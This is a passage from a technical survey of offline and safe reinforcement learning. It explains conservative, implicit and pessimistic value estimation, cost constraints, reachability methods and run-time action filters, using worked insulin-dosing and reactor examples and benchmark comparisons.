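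This assumes that fitted Q-evaluation ranks the policies correctly. Amad and van der Schaar argue that its errors tend to cancel in a comparison of two policies. That is plausible if the records cover both policies equally well, and in the six control tasks the data came from the candidate policies themselves. It is much less plausible when one policy stays close to past practice and the other relies on doses that nobody has given. They acknowledge that the twin may then copy fitted Q-evaluation's mistake. A twin trained this way can't serve as an independent check on fitted Q-evaluation, because it is trained to agree with it.

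## Which training methods lower the overestimation, and what do they cost?

Developers can reduce overestimation during training by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, lowering the estimated values of other actions, or leaving unrecorded actions out of the value calculation. All three methods make the policy less likely to depart from past practice. This helps when an estimation error makes a departure look good, but it also makes poor past practice harder to improve on.

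### Staying close to the recorded actions

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* comes from the paper in which Fujimoto and colleagues coined the term extrapolation error. As Chen and Chen (2025) explain in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it trains a generative model to propose only actions like those in the records. The learner then picks the proposal with the highest Q-value, both for its policy and for its training targets. With a short list of possible actions, a cut-off does the same job:

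$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat{Q}(s,a) \quad\text{among actions with}\quad \hat{\beta}(a|s) \ge c\,\max_{a'}\hat{\beta}(a'|s)$$

Here $\hat{\beta}(a|s)$ is the estimated probability that the operators take action $a$. If nurses hold the insulin rate 80% of the time in some state and $c$ is 0.3, the learner excludes every change that nurses make less than 24% of the time (0.3 × 80%). This keeps it from overrating an increase that nobody has tried, but also from adopting a good change that nurses make 20% of the time.

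A softer approach adds a penalty for departing from the data. *Behaviour cloning* means imitating the recorded actions, and TD3+BC adds a behaviour-cloning term to TD3, an algorithm for online learning. Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective for the policy as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[\,\hat{Q}(s,a') + \alpha\,\bar{Q}\,\log\pi(a|s)\,\big]$$

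The first term favours actions with high estimated values, and the second favours policies that make the recorded action $a$ likely. The factor $\bar{Q}$, the average size of the Q-values, keeps the balance between the two terms the same if someone rescales the rewards. With $\alpha = 0$ the method is plain TD3, and with a very large $\alpha$ it is imitation.

Constraining the policy does not correct the Q-function. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested BEAR, an earlier method that constrains the policy, on expert data from the Hopper robot. The highest Q-value among randomly chosen actions exceeded the Q-values of the recorded expert actions, the gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse.

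### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues' own method changes the Q-function. Let $\mu(a|s)$ be the distribution of actions to penalise, usually close to the learner's current policy, and let $\beta(a|s)$ be the behaviour policy, written $\pi_b$ in earlier formulas. Let $y(s,a)$ be the usual training target, the reward plus the discounted next value. If the Q-function is a table, the learner minimises this quantity in each state:

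$$\alpha\sum_a\big[\mu(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\big]\,Q(s,a) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \beta(a|s)\,\big[Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big]^2$$

The first sum pushes down the values of actions that $\mu$ favours and pushes up those of common recorded actions. The second keeps each value near its target, with more weight on actions that the data contain more often. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $Q(s,a)$ is zero:

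$$\alpha\big[\mu(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\big] + \beta(a|s)\big[Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big] = 0$$

Dividing by $\beta(a|s)$ gives the update:

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose nurses made a large insulin increase 1% of the time and held the rate the other 99%, while $\mu$ picks the increase 90% of the time. The penalty on the increase is $\alpha(0.9/0.01 - 1) = 89\alpha$. For holding the rate, the same formula gives $\alpha(0.1/0.99 - 1) \approx -0.9\alpha$, so its value rises by about $0.9\alpha$. The penalty on the increase is so large because there are few recorded examples to pull its value back toward the target. With no examples, nothing would counter the penalty, and the value in the table would fall without limit. The theory therefore assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data, and programmers can also clip the values.

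In the most common version, $\mu$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. If two actions have Q-values of 6 and 8, $\mu$ gives the second a probability of 88%. The penalty therefore applies mainly to the action with the highest current Q-value, and it weakens as that value drops.

### What the lower bound covers

The method guarantees a lower bound on the policy's value in each recorded state, not on each Q-value. When $\mu$ is the policy $\pi$ itself, the average amount that one update subtracts over the policy's actions is

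$$\alpha\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right) = \alpha\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\beta(a|s)} \;\ge\; 0$$

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the sum on the right as the Pearson chi-square divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if the policy matches the operators. In the insulin example it is 0.9 × 89 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 80, so each update lowers the policy's estimated value by $80\alpha$. These reductions add up through bootstrapping. If the mismatch were the same at every step and $\gamma$ were 0.95, the final estimate would be $1{,}600\alpha$ too low.

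The bound requires the setting $\alpha$ to be large enough to outweigh the random error in the records, and the policy to change slowly during training. The estimated value of a common action, such as holding the rate, can still be too high. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved their results for tables, linear functions and some neural networks, and left a full analysis of deep networks to later work.

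The bound held in all three of the paper's tests on Hopper data. The table gives the predicted value minus the true one. The "simpler version" leaves out the term that raises the values of recorded actions.

| Recorded data | Conservative Q-learning | Simpler version | Lowest of 20 Q-functions | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-skill and expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
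| Medium-skill | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

On data that combined random and expert behaviour, conservative Q-learning's policies scored between 91 and 111 on three simulated robots, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The best of the other methods scored 53, 11 and 3 on the same robots. On data from a single policy, conservative Q-learning roughly matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods.

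### Implicit Q-learning

*Implicit Q-learning* never uses the Q-value of an unrecorded action. It fits a second function, $V(s)$, to the Q-values of the recorded actions in each state. As Cetin and colleagues describe it, the fit minimises a lopsided squared error,

$$L_\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = \hat{Q}(s,a)-V(s)$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, a Q-value above $V$ counts nine times as heavily as one below it. Suppose 80% of the recorded actions in a state have a Q-value of 6 and 20% have a Q-value of 8. Then $V$ is 6.4 at $\tau = 0.5$ (the plain average), 7.4 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 7.9 at $\tau = 0.99$. As $\tau$ rises, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action without taking a maximum over all possible actions. The training target for $Q$ is $r + \gamma V(s')$.

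The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{(\hat{Q}-V)/\eta}$, where $\eta$ determines how strongly the policy favours actions with high values. If an action makes up 1% of the records and its Q-value is $3\eta$ above that of the alternative, the policy chooses it about 17% of the time. This rises to 80% if the difference is $6\eta$.

Implicit Q-learning therefore keeps errors for unrecorded actions out of the targets, but errors for rarely recorded actions can still enter. If five patients received a high dose and all did well by chance, the method does not lower the dose's estimated value to account for the small sample.

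*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) penalizes state-action pairs that are isolated in the data. The method measures each recorded pair's average distance to its ten nearest examples and lowers the reward when that distance is large. The 30% of examples in the densest regions get no penalty. All the penalties can be calculated before training starts, so they don't slow it down. On data with mixed skill levels, the average score for Hopper rose from 80.1 to 98.9, while the scores for the two other robots hardly changed. Each method had only five runs, and the results varied a lot, so the Hopper gain is about 1.9 standard errors and could be due to chance.

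Wanjari also tested the method on sepsis records. The policy's estimated advantage over the clinicians rose from −0.017 to 0.014, but that estimate is a difference between learned Q-values, so it can't show that patients would do better. The policy's vasopressor doses differed more from the clinicians' doses than those of ordinary implicit Q-learning did.

### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

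Another approach trains several Q-functions and subtracts a multiple of their spread from their average:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) - \kappa\,\sigma_Q(s,a)$$

With two Q-functions, the standard deviation is half the difference between them, so at $\kappa = 1$ the formula gives the lower of the two values. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this bound to choose the next action in each training target. They move the policy's action slightly in the direction that raises $Q_{\text{low}}$ fastest, which tends to be toward actions on which the two Q-functions agree. They report that this improved two existing methods on standard robot benchmarks.

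Ensembles have the same weakness in training as in evaluation, since their spread doesn't include errors that all the Q-functions share. In the Hopper tests above, even the lowest estimate from the 20 Q-functions was too high by thousands.

Methods that train a policy inside a learned model can subtract the margin from the reward instead, giving $r - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty about the next state. This doesn't reliably fix the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues found.

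### What pessimism guarantees

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, worked out what a learner gains from such margins in general. Their algorithm starts from the last decision of an episode and works backwards. At each step $h$ it estimates the reward plus the next value, subtracts a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and picks the action with the highest result. Suppose that, with high probability, the margins are at least as large as the estimation errors for every state and action. Then the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ falls short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$ by at most

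$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

With a single decision, the proof takes one line. Let $\hat{a}$ be the action with the highest lower bound, $a^*$ the best action, $q$ the true values and $\hat{q}$ the estimates. Then

$$q(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{q}(\hat{a})-\Gamma(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{q}(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; q(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*)$$

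The shortfall depends only on the margin for the *best* action. Poor coverage of bad actions in the records doesn't add to it, because a large margin keeps the learner from choosing them by mistake. Without margins, the shortfall also depends on errors for whichever action the learner overrates. Jin and colleagues call this second source of loss "spurious correlation", because the same data determine both the errors and the choice of action.

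In the earlier drug example, rewards range from −10 to 1. All five patients who received the high dose did well, so its estimated value is 1, while 5,000 patients received the standard dose, which has an estimate of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound by subtracting a margin from each estimate, 6.0 for the high dose and 0.19 for the standard dose. The lower bounds are −5.0 and 0.31, so the learner correctly keeps the standard dose.

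But if the high dose were harmless and worth 1 every time, the learner would need about 380 examples of it before switching to it. Margins that depend only on the number of examples are larger than necessary when outcomes vary little, so *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends margins that use the observed variance. With no variation in the recorded outcomes, about 185 examples would be enough under the variance-based inequality from the earlier discussion of lower bounds.

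Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the guarantee through coverage. They define

$$C^* = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}$$

which is the largest factor by which the best policy visits any state and action more often than the operators did. With $S$ states and $N$ records, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of their pessimistic algorithm is at most about

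$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

Their analysis also holds when the learned policy is compared with any other policy instead of the best one, $\pi^*$. The ratio is 1 for the operators' own policy, so with enough data the learned policy should be at most slightly worse than current practice. If a policy needs an action missing from the records, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. Pessimism therefore guarantees an average return nearly as high as that of any policy the records cover well, but the guarantee doesn't cover how often the learned policy causes harm.

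With 750 states, as in the AI Clinician, a $C^*$ of 10 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the theorem needs about 24 billion records to guarantee a value within 1 of the best, out of a possible 20. The same paper's lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method could do this with fewer than about 54 million. Real problems may be much easier than the worst case, but a developer can't cite the theorem as evidence that a policy trained on a few thousand patients is good.

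Plain imitation sometimes does better than pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that, in problems with one state and one decision, if operators choose the best action more than half the time, the error from always choosing their most common action shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. The error bound for the pessimistic rule shrinks only as one over the square root of the amount of data.

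### Sensible behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimism can produce good policies even when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many of them on data whose true rewards had been replaced with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. On several Hopper datasets, a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC often did much better with these false rewards than the policy that had collected the data. In some cases it beat the version trained on the true rewards, and the robot also stayed upright longer.

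The explanation is that recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing after a fall, and a pessimistic learner assigns a low value to whatever the data don't cover. The best way to stay in recorded states is to avoid falling, and in the Hopper data, longer runs also tended to have higher returns. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, stay in states the data cover.

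The effect disappears when the data lack this pattern. All the HalfCheetah records have the same length, and false rewards mostly gave results no better than imitation on them. False rewards also did worse than the true rewards on Hopper and Walker2d data from many different policies, because a policy could stay within that data in many ways and only some were good. Not every algorithm benefited from false rewards, and conservative Q-learning trained with them failed almost completely on Walker2d.

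A high benchmark score may therefore be due more to the data collection method than to what the algorithm learned from the rewards. Li and colleagues suggest training on false rewards as a control. Their safety result is that the learned policy will probably be safe if the data cover only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. Records of uneventful driving might come close to meeting these conditions, but hospital records include dangerous lows and deaths, so a policy could stay within the recorded states and still lead to those outcomes. In intensive care, a record can also end early because the patient recovered, so a preference for long records could be wrong.

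Developers can try to create the right conditions by deleting unsafe steps from the training data. In preliminary tests on simulated safety tasks, this simple filter matched the best specialised methods on most of them, but not on those where a robot has to move in a circle.

### Lost improvement

The most direct cost of pessimism is that the learner passes up real improvements. In the insulin example, conservative Q-learning lowers the value of the large increase by $89\alpha$ and raises that of holding the rate by $0.9\alpha$. If the increase is truly better by 5, it still has the higher value after this update only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.056. (With the exponential version of $\mu$, the penalty shrinks as the value falls, so the final effect is milder.)

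This penalty also depends on the action's share of the records, so even 50,000 examples don't reduce it if they make up only 1% of the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues note that a smaller $\alpha$ is enough when there are more data. The developer can therefore lower $\alpha$, but that weakens the protection for every other action too.

Conservative training hurts performance most when the recorded behaviour is poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert and random data for two robots and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the proportion of random data grew. Some decline is to be expected, since a higher proportion of random data means a lower proportion of expert data.

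Cetin and colleagues avoided that problem by adding data and changing nothing else. They first trained learners on records from one task, then added records from other tasks with the same robot. On a simulated humanoid, the added records lowered implicit Q-learning's score from 74.8 to 26.1 and TD3+BC's from 47.1 to 11.7, where 100 is the best return in the data. Plain TD3, which has no protection against overestimation, improved on all four robots, although its average score was still below those of the cautious methods.

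After more than 50,000 experiments, Cetin and colleagues concluded that network size mattered most. Larger networks greatly improved all three cautious methods on the mixed data. People may attribute the losses to too much caution, since the extra records pull the policy toward actions meant for other tasks, but some losses may come from networks too small to represent everything in the data.

Chen and Chen try to reduce the drawbacks of correcting overestimation by using a milder correction. Their method moves each training target part of the way toward the current Q-value of the policy's action, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between that action and the recorded one. They report better results than earlier methods on standard robot tasks. In their tests, stronger constraints made the values more conservative. The Q-value that the targets move toward can be too high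 if the policy's action is unfamiliar, so the method still depends on the distance penalty to limit overestimation.

Another drawback is that policies from earlier offline methods often get worse as soon as they start training online with new trials, even if they recover later. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) found that this happened even with datasets large enough to learn an optimal policy. Their method trains the Q-function so that its values rise toward actions that are common in high-return records. In all six simulated tasks, with 200,000 online steps, its policies moved to online training without a drop in performance. In four of them, it reduced the total shortfall during online training by 34–58% compared with the best alternative. With a real robot or patient, a temporary drop could mean damage or injury, so avoiding it might matter more than the final score.

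### Choosing the strength without a simulator

Each of these methods has at least one setting that controls how cautious it is ($c$, $\alpha$, $\tau$, $\eta$, $\kappa$ or $\lambda$). Researchers usually choose its value by running the policies, which a hospital can't do. Cetin and colleagues, for example, tried a range of settings for each method and dataset and kept those with the highest measured return.

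Off-policy evaluation is a poor substitute, as it was in Qin and colleagues' tests. Choosing the setting with the highest estimated value is particularly risky, because a less cautious setting lets the policy favor actions whose values are overestimated, and an evaluation that shares those errors will rate the least cautious setting highest.

Theory doesn't give the developer a value for $\alpha$ either, because the smallest safe $\alpha$ in Kumar, Zhou and colleagues' theorem depends on how variable the rewards and transitions are, which the developer doesn't know exactly. Their program can adjust $\alpha$ automatically during training, but only to meet a threshold that someone has to choose.

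### Harm that the records make familiar

Penalties for unfamiliar actions do little to correct overestimated values for common ones. In the earlier invented hospital, where hidden severity made treatment look harmful, half the records show no treatment. For a policy that never treats anyone, conservative Q-learning would therefore lower the value of withholding treatment by only $\alpha(1/0.5 - 1) = \alpha$, compared with $89\alpha$ for the rare insulin increase. Implicit Q-learning and batch-constrained learning would also allow this policy, since the records contain 500 examples of withholding treatment.

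The formal guarantees don't cover hidden severity. Jin and colleagues assume that each recorded outcome follows the probabilities that would apply if the policy had chosen the same action in the same state. Hidden severity breaks this assumption, so more data would shrink the margins without correcting the wrong estimate.

These methods can miss a harmful habit in the same way. If most clinicians give too much of a sedative, every method described here treats that dose as well supported. If the reward leaves out a hazard, an accurate or even pessimistic value estimate leaves it out too. This may partly explain why DeepVent, a conservative policy, broke safety limits in more of the simulated ventilator patients than clinicians did. To address such a hazard, a developer needs to measure the harm itself, and can then use that measurement to train a separate cost critic.

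## Can a separate estimate of harm, or a filter on actions, keep the policy safe?

A separate estimate of harm prevents a learner from accepting more injuries in exchange for reward without anyone noticing. But if that estimate is learned from the same records as the value estimate, it has the same gaps, and the learner can exploit errors in both. A filter that checks each action before it takes effect protects only against dangers that the filter's model can predict.

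### Putting a limit on expected cost

The usual approach gives each step a *cost*, $c$, as well as a reward. The cost is 0 if the step is safe and positive if it crosses a safety limit. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest value among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit $\ell$:

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \ell$$

Here $V_r^{\pi}$ is the value as before, and $V_c^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted sum of the costs. A *cost critic* is a second Q-function that predicts the costs following each action. If a severe low has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the earlier dosing policy exceeds the limit whatever its rewards are, because it caused a severe low in 2% of episodes.

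Many learners turn the constraint back into a penalty. They maximise $V_r - \lambda(V_c - \ell)$, raising the price of harm, $\lambda$, when the expected cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the penalty into the reward, so that any offline algorithm can do the training:

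$$r' = r - \lambda\big(c - (1-\gamma)\ell\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\ell = 0.1$, a safe step earns a bonus of $0.005\lambda$, and a violation with a cost of 1 loses $0.995\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ is difficult because it requires knowing the new policy's expected cost, which nobody has measured.

The constraint also applies only to the average across episodes. If each unsafe step counts as 1 and the limit is 5 per episode, a policy can pass with no unsafe steps in 19 episodes and 100 in the twentieth.

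### Why predicted costs tend to be too low

A learner that looks for high returns and low costs favours actions whose returns it overestimates and whose costs it underestimates. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes this underestimation of costs. Suppose 20 possible doses each harm 10% of patients, the limit is 5%, and the estimates of harm have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Any one dose has about a 5% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 does, and the learner can then choose it.

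A pessimistic method therefore has to raise cost estimates. An estimator that defaults to 0 for actions missing from the data, as ordinary importance sampling does, gives them the lowest possible cost. Since most recorded steps have no cost, a network may well predict a cost near 0 for a dose absent from its training data.

Li and colleagues train several cost critics, each of which predicts a range of possible costs. They pool the predictions and drop the lowest ones before averaging. If the pooled predictions are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, dropping the two zeros raises the average from 2 to 3.3. Their learners collected new data during training, so the results don't show how well the method works offline. If every critic predicts almost no cost for an unfamiliar dose, dropping the lowest predictions changes little.

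A cost critic also needs an assumption about later decisions. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state lead to a cost of 1 and the other half to none. With the asymmetric squared error from implicit Q-learning, the state's estimated cost equals the setting $\tau$. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.7, which gives more weight to the higher-cost actions. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses 0.5 or less, with the aim of estimating the lowest cost that a policy could achieve from that state. A low estimate from this second method means that later decisions can avoid harm, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

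### Penalising or reweighting recorded actions

*Constraints-penalised Q-learning* (CPQ), which Xu, Zhan and Zhu introduced in 2022, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. According to Chemingui and colleagues, it then updates the reward Q-function using only safe transitions. For example, an 8-unit insulin increase that nobody has tried gets a high predicted harm, so its overestimated value isn't used in the targets for earlier decisions. The method relies on a generative model to recognise unfamiliar actions, and Yang and colleagues warn that the penalty can distort the value estimates.

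COptiDICE, also from 2022, chooses how often the policy should visit each recorded state and action. It weights the recorded rewards and costs by the density ratios described earlier, then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost under the limit. The weights must also be consistent with the dynamics, since a policy can't visit a state more often than its earlier actions lead there.

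Suppose the records contain one-decision episodes with two doses. The weaker dose earns a reward of 1 and causes harm 1% of the time, while the stronger one earns 2 and appears to cause harm 10% of the time. If harm is limited to 5%, the best mixture gives the stronger dose to 44% of patients. If that dose really causes harm 20% of the time, the policy's true rate of harm is 9.4%, nearly twice the limit. Reweighting avoids extrapolating to unrecorded doses, but it pushes the policy's estimated harm up to the limit, so even a modest underestimate means the true rate exceeds it.

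### Asking whether harm is still avoidable

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it has not yet broken any safety limit, but no action can prevent the crash. *Reachability* methods try to identify such states. They define a number $h(s)$ that is positive if state $s$ violates a limit and negative if it doesn't, and then calculate

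$$V_h^{*}(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

This is the worst violation on the path from $s$ under the policy that minimizes it. A state is *feasible* if this value is at most 0. At 30 metres the car is in a feasible state, but only if it starts braking within a quarter of a second.

FISOR, a 2024 method, learns this function from recorded data, then maximises reward in feasible states and minimises future violations in the others. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. They note that taking the minimum over all possible actions would make the hazard estimate too low, because it would include actions missing from the data. Their method instead gives more weight to the safest recorded actions and uses the higher of two hazard estimates.

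Both methods discount the future, which can hide distant harm. In Keswani and colleagues' version, $h$ is −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation, and the training target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\big(h(s), V_h(s')\big)$$

If every policy leads to a violation in exactly $n$ steps, the value converges to $26\gamma^n - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative once $n$ reaches 325, so the method classifies the state as feasible even though harm is certain. This error could matter for a drug that builds up slowly in the body.

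Brahmanage and Kumar extend the idea to a budget for total cost. The policy may take an action only if the lowest achievable future cost after it, $Q_C^*(s,a)$, fits within the remaining budget $\delta$. After each step they update the budget to

$$\delta' = V_C^{*}(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^{*}(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 3, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest achievable cost is 0 or to one where it is 4. The average is 2, so the policy is allowed to take the action. If the budget stayed at 3, the policy would have no permitted action in the second state. The formula instead sets the budgets to 1 and 5, which still average 3.

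Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if the cost functions are exact and some policy can meet the limit on average, every policy restricted in this way does. Half the episodes in the example may still have a cost of up to 5. If the learned cost function is too low, the policy can take actions whose true cost is more than the limit allows.

### Reducing cost before seeking reward

*Lexicographic* methods rank their goals in strict order, so no amount of reward can compensate for missing a higher goal. Yang and colleagues first train a policy to minimise harm, then train the same network to increase reward. In a driving task, they put avoiding crashes first, controlling speed second and reward last. Policies trained on a weighted sum of the three goals were never as safe, even with crash weights from 10 to 5,000.

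The implementation follows this order less strictly, because the reward phase changes the network that learned to be safe. The method therefore relies on a penalty to limit harm. One suggested way to set the penalty uses the harm recorded in a random batch of data, which may be a poor guide to the harm the new policy would cause.

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to

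$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of records and $C$ is a coverage ratio like $C^*$ in the earlier guarantee for pessimism, but for the learned policy. Making $C$ 100 times larger makes the bound ten times looser, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes it 25 times looser. For a policy that uses an action missing from the records, there is again no bound. The researchers acknowledge that $C$ is hard to estimate in practice and that their analysis needs enough examples of safe behaviour.

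### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Researchers usually compare these methods on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Zuxin Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. It provides recorded data for 38 simulated tasks, which include keeping a robot under a speed limit, keeping a robot inside a boundary, and driving a car in traffic. Researchers train policies on the data and then run them in the simulators. They scale returns so that 0 corresponds to the worst recorded episode and 1 to the best. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is within the limit.

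Keswani and colleagues tested eight methods on 26 of the tasks, with a cost limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. The table shows six of them:

| Method | Tasks over the cost limit | Return, Safety-Gymnasium | Return, Bullet-Safety-Gym | Return, MetaDrive driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | 26 of 26 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning with a cost penalty | 25 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
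| COptiDICE | 24 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| CPQ | 14 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| FISOR | 0 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Keswani and colleagues' method | 0 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The feasibility methods met every limit, usually with lower returns than the methods that exceeded limits. CPQ was sometimes too cautious and sometimes unsafe. It met all nine driving limits but earned less than the worst recorded episode, which suggests that its cars hardly drove. In a task where a ball has to run between two boundaries, it earned a return of 0.85 but incurred nearly 14 times the permitted cost.

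Results for older methods vary a lot between papers. For the same ball task and cost limit, Chemingui and colleagues report a CPQ return of 0.09 and a cost of 2.2 times the limit. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the same CPQ figures as Keswani and colleagues on four tasks, but one paper divides costs by a limit of 10 and the other by a limit of 5, so at least one set of costs is probably on the wrong scale.

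An average cost within the limit can also conceal an unsafe policy. Chemingui and colleagues' method stayed within a limit of 5 on all eight tasks in their main comparison, while COptiDICE exceeded it on seven, CPQ on three and FISOR on two. On one drone task, the method's average cost was 0.68 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across three trained policies. Since costs can't be negative, two of those policies must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit. Keswani and colleagues' results for one car task imply a similar failure, at about 1.9 times the limit. Each policy also ran for only 20 episodes. Even if none of those episodes had a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's violation rate would be 14%.

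A low violation rate isn't enough if the policy can't complete its task. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested policies on a navigation task built from ship records in the Singapore Strait. Another method, CCAC, had the lowest rate of close encounters, 0.11, but a success rate of 0. Its ships averaged 21 metres per second, compared with 4.4 in the records. Brahmanage and Kumar's policy had a success rate of 0.88 and a close-encounter rate of 0.26, slightly below the recorded ships' 0.30.

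All the DSRL costs come from simulator runs, so they don't show that anyone could have verified these policies from records alone. Chemingui and colleagues avoid off-policy evaluation of cost because they consider it "highly unstable" and say errors can build up over repeated rounds. Their method instead chooses $\lambda$ from a short list by trial and error during training. But each trial still needs a rough estimate of the policy's value, and their proof assumes that this estimate is right on average. They also used simulator results to choose how many values to list, which a hospital without a simulator couldn't do.

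### Correcting each action before it takes effect

A run-time filter can work with an existing policy without retraining it. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) tested one on a simulated polymer reactor. The policy adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The target temperature is 350 or 355 K, depending on the product, and the reaction runs away at about 365 K.

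The filter predicts a cost $\hat{c}(s,a)$ for the proposed action, then moves the action in the direction that lowers this cost fastest:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a \hat{c}(s,a)$$

The network's design makes the predicted cost *convex* in the action, meaning that its graph curves upward or is straight, so the correction can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its neighbors but not the lowest overall. This restriction made the predictions less accurate, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network, but the convex network controlled the reactor more reliably. The two networks often recommended changing the coolant in opposite directions.

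The researchers trained the policies and the cost networks on 100 recorded runs per scenario from ordinary controllers with varied settings. Scores range from 0 for the worst recorded run to 100 for the best. The filter raised the average score of an imitating policy from 39.5 to 71.3, but the average for implicit Q-learning barely changed, from 92.0 to 92.3. In the startup scenario, the filter lowered the implicit Q-learning policy's average from 98.6 to 96.7 but raised the score of its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1.

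This is good evidence of better control, but the "cost" measures the reactor's distance from its target concentration and temperature, not the risk of a runaway. The filter made the imitating policy *more* aggressive. The initiator feed increased faster and there was some overshoot, although the reactor stayed within safe bounds.

Convexity guarantees only that a small enough step lowers the *predicted* cost, and that prediction need not rise outside the data. If the recorded cost falls steadily as the feed increases, a convex network can extend that linear trend to feeds at which the reactor would run away. Durkin and colleagues list uncertainty estimates and safety over several steps as future work.

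### Barrier functions and certificates of recovery

A *control barrier function* $B(s)$ is positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. The filter finds the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$B(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,B(s)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The margin can then shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step, so it never falls below zero. This guarantee requires a correct prediction of the next state and at least one action that satisfies the condition at every step.

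Suppose $B$ is the patient's glucose minus 70, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. At 100 mg/dL, the next reading must be at least 85. The model predicts that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 3, so the filter cuts a proposed dose of 8 units to 5. If each unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 7, those 5 units take it to 65, below the limit of 70. V-OCBF, a method that Wang and Zhang describe, learns both the barrier function and the model of the next state from offline data, so either could be wrong for unfamiliar actions.

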